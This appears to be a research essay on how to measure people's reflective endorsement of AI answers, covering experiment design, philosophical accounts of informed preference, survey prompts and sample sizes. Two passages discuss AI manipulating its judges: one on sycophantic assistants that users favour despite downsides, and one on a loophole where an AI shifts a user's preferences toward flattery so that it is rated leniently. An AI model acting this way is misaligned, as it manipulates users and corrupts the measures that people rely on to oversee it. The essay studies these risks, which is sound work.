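An experiment could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of learning something new in the meantime. Researchers could write AI answers about visiting an invented town, so participants couldn't look anything up. Some answers would be sound, and others would contain an error, such as recommending a Sunday bus that doesn't run. Everyone would read the answers on the first day and be randomly assigned to rate them either that day or two days later. Half of each group would see the correct bus timetable just before rating.

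Everyone would see the answers again when giving their ratings, so forgetting could not explain a difference. They would rate each answer only once, because people who remember their first rating may try to be consistent with it. The table shows invented average ratings of a faulty answer on a seven-point scale.

| | Without the timetable | With the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Rated on the first day | 5.6 | 4.3 |
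| Rated two days later | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Here, waiting alone lowers the rating by 0.2 points and the timetable alone lowers it by 1.3. Together they lower it by 1.6 rather than 1.5, so the timetable has slightly more effect after a wait. A researcher who compared only first-day ratings without the timetable and later ratings with it would find the full 1.6-point drop, and could easily attribute it to the wait when most of it came from the timetable.

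Waiting might change people's ratings because their first reaction fades or because they think more about the answers. To separate these effects, the researchers could ask some of the people who wait to think about the answers before the next session, and let the others expect that session to be about something else. Another group could rate the answers from memory, which would show how much forgetting affects the ratings.

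| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ratings change only when people see the timetable | new information matters, and people could have it without waiting |
| Ratings change after two days even if people didn't expect to rate the answers | a first reaction fades, though some people may have thought about the answers anyway |
| Ratings change only if people were asked to think during the wait | extra thought matters, and time alone does not |
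| Ratings change only when people can't see the answers again | people have forgotten part of what they read |
| Ratings of sound and faulty answers fall by the same amount | people have become stricter, but no better at telling the answers apart |

Waiting makes ratings more accurate only if it widens the gap between the ratings of sound and faulty answers. Researchers would therefore need to compare ratings of both kinds of answer, not just check whether ratings fell.

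They would also need many participants. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study needs about 21 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the timetable's effect of 1.3 points. The same chance of detecting the 0.2-point effect of waiting requires nearly 900 per group. A small study could therefore find a clear effect of new information but miss a real effect of waiting.

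## What the findings mean for measures of reflective endorsement

Some researchers and AI companies want a better standard for AI systems than the ratings people give on the spot, because people can like an answer that serves them badly. They propose using reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of an answer or interaction after thinking back on it. But measuring reflective endorsement requires asking people for it, and how they are asked may change what they say.

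### Two ways of defining it

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It uses reflective endorsement to decide how far people should depend on an AI assistant: depending on it is acceptable if the person would approve of doing so after thinking it over. A user who wants some code, for example, might have no wish to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

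This standard requires Claude to predict what the person would endorse after reflecting, without surveying anyone. Askell and colleagues don't specify how long the person would reflect or what they would know, and they warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. To find out whether Claude predicts well, Anthropic would have to ask users, and would need to choose a prompt for their reflection.

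Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn reflective endorsement into a formal condition. They write τ for everything that happens between a person and an AI system over some period, including changes in what the person believes and wants. The person's preferences at the end of the period, time T, are θ_T. An AI system's way of acting is acceptable if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction when they look back from time T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Within that limit and several others, the system tries to improve the person's well-being as far as it can estimate it.

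D is high when the person would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. Suppose an AI assistant has written someone's spreadsheet formulas for a year. Asking "How satisfied are you?" doesn't measure D very well, because the question mentions no alternative. Asking "Would you rather the assistant had taught you the formulas as it went along?" measures D better.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to determine D, which parts of the past to treat as changeable, and what to do when a person's immediate wants conflict with their longer-term values. The result also depends on T, since the spreadsheet user may be grateful in March but regretful in December, after failing a test at a job interview.

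On its own, the condition has a loophole, because the AI system can influence the preferences later used to judge it. An assistant that gradually made someone fond of flattery would be judged leniently at time T. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far the system may shift a person's preferences from how they would have developed under some baseline. Under another condition, the system may not increase the factual errors on which those preferences rest.

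They also write that asking for preferences "is itself an intervention in preference formation". If so, a survey can change θ_T while measuring it. This is the third view of reflection, and it applies to reflective endorsement as much as to a thumbs-up.

### What an informed person would want

Both definitions draw on an older idea in philosophy, that a person's good is what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author, explains that people often want things out of ignorance. For example, someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach.

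Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this idea in 1874. In 1971 John Rawls suggested that a person's good is the plan they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton defined it as what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. The extra step handles cases such as someone going to the cinema, who should look up when the film starts even though a fully informed version of them would already know and so wouldn't want to.

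If a person's desires decide what is good for them, a critic might ask why anyone should correct those desires. David Enoch compares the correction to putting a fresh battery in a watch, which makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order, none of which requires knowing the favourite in advance.

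The ice-cream test suggests a rule for surveys, though Sobel was not writing about them. Designers have a good reason to use a prompt if it helps people see the AI answer as it is, but a poor one if they chose it because it produces the ratings they expected. Unlike Wilson and Schooler's jam study, the ice-cream test doesn't require tasters to explain their preferences.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the appeal to fully informed preferences "unworkable". One of his objections, known as "too many voices", is that people's outlooks change. A fully informed version of someone at 20 may give different advice from a fully informed version at 60, and we would need an argument to show that they would agree. Picking one version seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh their wishes against each other.

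In reply, crazy88 and a co-author propose a kind of parliament, in which simulated versions of the person from different times and possible lives vote and bargain. They offer the vote as a way to find out what is good for the person, not as a definition of it, so it can be useful without being perfect. They are discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

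Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, offers a more modest reply. He distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which require complete information and unlimited powers of thought, from "informed" ones, which require only reasonably accurate information and reasonably considered judgment. In his view, objections like Sobel's count only against the ideal kind.

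Asking what a moderately informed person would endorse helps because it doesn't require knowledge no one could have. It doesn't entirely solve the problem of conflicting answers, since a moderately informed person can also change their mind between March and December. This standard is still the one that matters for surveys, because no company can question a fully informed user. A company can at least ask several times and treat disagreement between the replies as part of the result.

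### What one survey records

A survey records what people endorse after one prompt, at one time, given what they know then. Suppose the spreadsheet user is asked, "What has the assistant helped you finish this year?" They think of twelve monthly reports and approve of how they have used it. Asked instead, "Which of these tasks could you now do without it?", they may disapprove. They have reflected honestly both times, and neither reply is obviously the one they would settle on. The students who listed reasons in the poster study also gave considered judgments, but those judgments seem not to have lasted.

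Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue system with this problem in mind. In principle, people repeat a cycle of examples, suggestions and second thoughts until they say their view has stopped changing. In the studies, the researchers allowed at most one repetition to save time. Even so, the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the study of respectful behaviour and 18 in the driving study. Most companies couldn't ask users for that much time after every conversation, so they will have to rely on shorter prompts and find out how much those prompts affect the results.

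### Four checks on a rating

Four questions help show whether a rating should be called reflective endorsement. Three use criteria introduced at the start (stability, later behaviour and accuracy), and the other compares prompts.

To test whether ratings are stable, the same people should judge the same answers again some weeks later, after the same prompt. If someone has learned in the meantime that an answer was false, a lower rating is a correction and shouldn't count as instability.

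Unstable ratings also limit what the other checks can find. In the standard theory of measurement, if people's first and second ratings correlate at r, their expected correlation with any other measure is at most √r, even if that measure is free of error. With r = .49, the limit is .70. A weak correlation between considered judgments and later choices might therefore mean only that the judgments were noisy.

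**Do different prompts produce the same judgments?** Fumagalli describes a rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel that suits this check. Under this rule, one option is clearly better for a person if they never choose the other when both are available. If their choice varies with features of the setting that shouldn't matter, it is indeterminate which option is better for them, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake.

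A user might prefer answer A after a prompt about feelings and answer B after a prompt about evidence. If the second prompt led them to notice a false date in A, their first choice was based on a mistake, and the second should count. If the answers differ only in warmth and brevity, the user has no settled preference.

Bernheim concedes that the rule gives little guidance when people's choices are very often inconsistent. But Fumagalli points out that researchers can still give a range. When the amount people will pay for something depends on how they are asked, the lowest and highest amounts are still informative. A company could similarly report, for example, that between 58% and 71% of users endorse a feature, depending on the prompt.

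Some choices would change even if the prompt stayed the same, so this check needs a comparison in which people see the same prompt twice. If, for example, 30% of choices change in that comparison and 42% change when the second prompt is different, the change of prompt accounts for about 12 percentage points and ordinary inconsistency for the other 30.

One way to check a rating of reflective endorsement is to see whether it predicts later choices, since a person who endorses an assistant's blunt style should tend to keep it when they could switch. This check can be misleading when an AI flatters its users. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AI systems. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like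 to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system were more likely to mention objective advice.

In another of their studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these systems every other day for three weeks or used no AI. Those who used the agreeable system consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with others.

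People therefore favored the agreeable system both in their ratings and in choosing to continue, but a possible downside appeared in an outcome the ratings didn't measure. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned that measure as exploratory. They also didn't ask people whether they would still endorse the agreeable system if they knew about the effect. Some might, just as some people knowingly choose an easy novel over a demanding one.

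Choices that people make in advance may be a better test of reflective endorsement than the choice to carry on. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often plan to be patient but take the immediate reward when the time comes. A company could tell users about findings like these and then ask them to choose the assistant's default style for the next month. Nobody seems to have compared such choices with ratings made after a reflection prompt.

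**Does the rating track accuracy where accuracy is known?** People can sincerely endorse an answer because they believe something false. For beliefs about the future, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a museum will be open on Monday. An AI model wrongly says that it will be, and the user's estimate rises to 95%. Until Monday, the user may well endorse the answer however much they reflect. But the museum is closed that day, so the AI's answer increased the user's error from .60² = .36 to .95² ≈ .90.

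Researchers can run this check by including answers with known faults and testing whether the prompt to reflect widens the gap between the ratings of sound and faulty answers. A wider gap would be little evidence that the prompt also helps with matters of taste, so companies should report results for different kinds of question separately.

### Five designs compared

No experiment has compared the main survey designs on ratings of AI answers. The evidence for each comes mostly from other judgments.

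| Design | Best available support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rate first, reflect second, and keep both ratings | a field study of AI conversations with eight people | the first rating influences the second |
| Ask for evidence instead of motives | quotations raised the accuracy of web-page ratings from 65% to 80% | raters can't quote what is missing |
| Ask for the case against | it reduced overconfidence in general-knowledge answers | raters may invent weak objections |
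| Ask about the feeling without an explanation | in two 1986 studies, attention to feelings did not disrupt attitudes as reasons did | flattery feels good |
| Randomise the prompt | random assignment revealed the effect of reasons in the poster study | each prompt needs enough raters |

If people rate an answer before they see the reflection prompt, the prompt can't affect their momentary rating. If the company also keeps the rating they give after reflecting, it can look at the cases where the two differ instead of assuming the later one is right. Gebreegziabher and colleagues take this approach in the BITE study, and say that their tool doesn't decide which rating is "correct".

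The drawback is that someone who has just rated an answer 6 out of 7 may reflect mainly on why it deserves a 6, as Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests. The company could check for this by having some raters reflect before they give any rating. If their ratings differ from everyone else's second ratings, the first rating has influenced the second.

Asking for evidence has the strongest support of the five for factual questions. Choice blindness is another reason to prefer it to asking for motives. When raters can't judge a claim unaided, the prompt should come with a source.

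Asking raters for the case against an answer is most useful when they have a stake in the answer, as when an AI takes their side in a quarrel. Raters should write the objection themselves, because AI-written arguments misled people in the study by Palta and colleagues. Even then, Li and colleagues' test of a solitary writing task suggests that asking for an objection may achieve little on its own.

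A question about feelings suits a bedtime story or a condolence message, where the reader's feelings are much of what matters, but it is a poor choice for personal advice. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the agreeable system consistently felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the weeks. Yet people in a separate study rated its practical advice and new perspectives no better than those of the neutral system. A survey that asked only "How did this conversation make you feel?" would have favoured the agreeable system.

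Randomising the prompt shows how much of the result comes from the prompt, which a company with only one prompt can't find out, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgment. It can be combined with any of the other designs. For example, after users give a momentary rating, the software could randomly ask some for evidence, some for an objection and some for nothing before they all rate again. The group asked for nothing shows how much ratings change just because people rate twice.

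### How large a test would have to be

Suppose a company wants to know whether an evidence prompt improves raters' judgments of whether AI answers are acceptable. It compares their judgments with those of a panel of experts who have checked every answer. Without the prompt, 65% of the raters' judgments agree with the panel's. The company would consider the prompt worthwhile if it raised agreement to 70%.

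If every judgment came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is .65 and p₂ is .70. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the target of 80% power, which means that four out of five studies will detect a true rise of 5 points. The formula gives 7.84 × .4375 / .0025, or about 1,370 judgments per group.

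In practice, each rater would judge many answers, say 20. Careful raters tend to agree with the panel repeatedly and careless ones to disagree repeatedly, so 20 judgments from one person carry less information than one judgment from each of 20 people. The correction is to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If ρ is .05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × .05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,675 judgments, which takes 134 raters.

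Treating those 2,675 judgments as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. The correlation of .05 is only an assumption, and the company should estimate the actual value in a small pilot. If it were .20, the multiplier would be 4.8 and each group would need 330 raters. At .05, each group would need at least 69 raters, no matter how many judgments each person made.

The size of the expected gain matters even more. If an evidence prompt helped as much with AI answers as it did with web pages, where accuracy rose by 15 points, about 14 raters per group would be enough on the same assumptions. Planning for such a large effect would be risky, since unpaid users differ from crowd workers and AI answers are often harder to check. Comparing each of four prompts with no prompt would take 191 raters in each of the five groups, or 955 in all, using a stricter threshold to allow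 for the four comparisons.

The company should assign each rater to one prompt throughout. A rater who has learned to look for evidence may keep doing so after the prompt disappears, which would make the groups too similar. The study should also use many different answers, because having 134 people judge the same 20 would mainly show what the prompt does for those 20.

Agreement with experts is a suitable measure of accuracy, but reflective endorsement also concerns what raters themselves would settle on. The company could invite all the raters back a month later, show them the panel's factual corrections and ask for a final verdict. It could then compare how often each group's original ratings match those verdicts. If the company expects a fifth of the raters not to return, it should start with 168 in each group.
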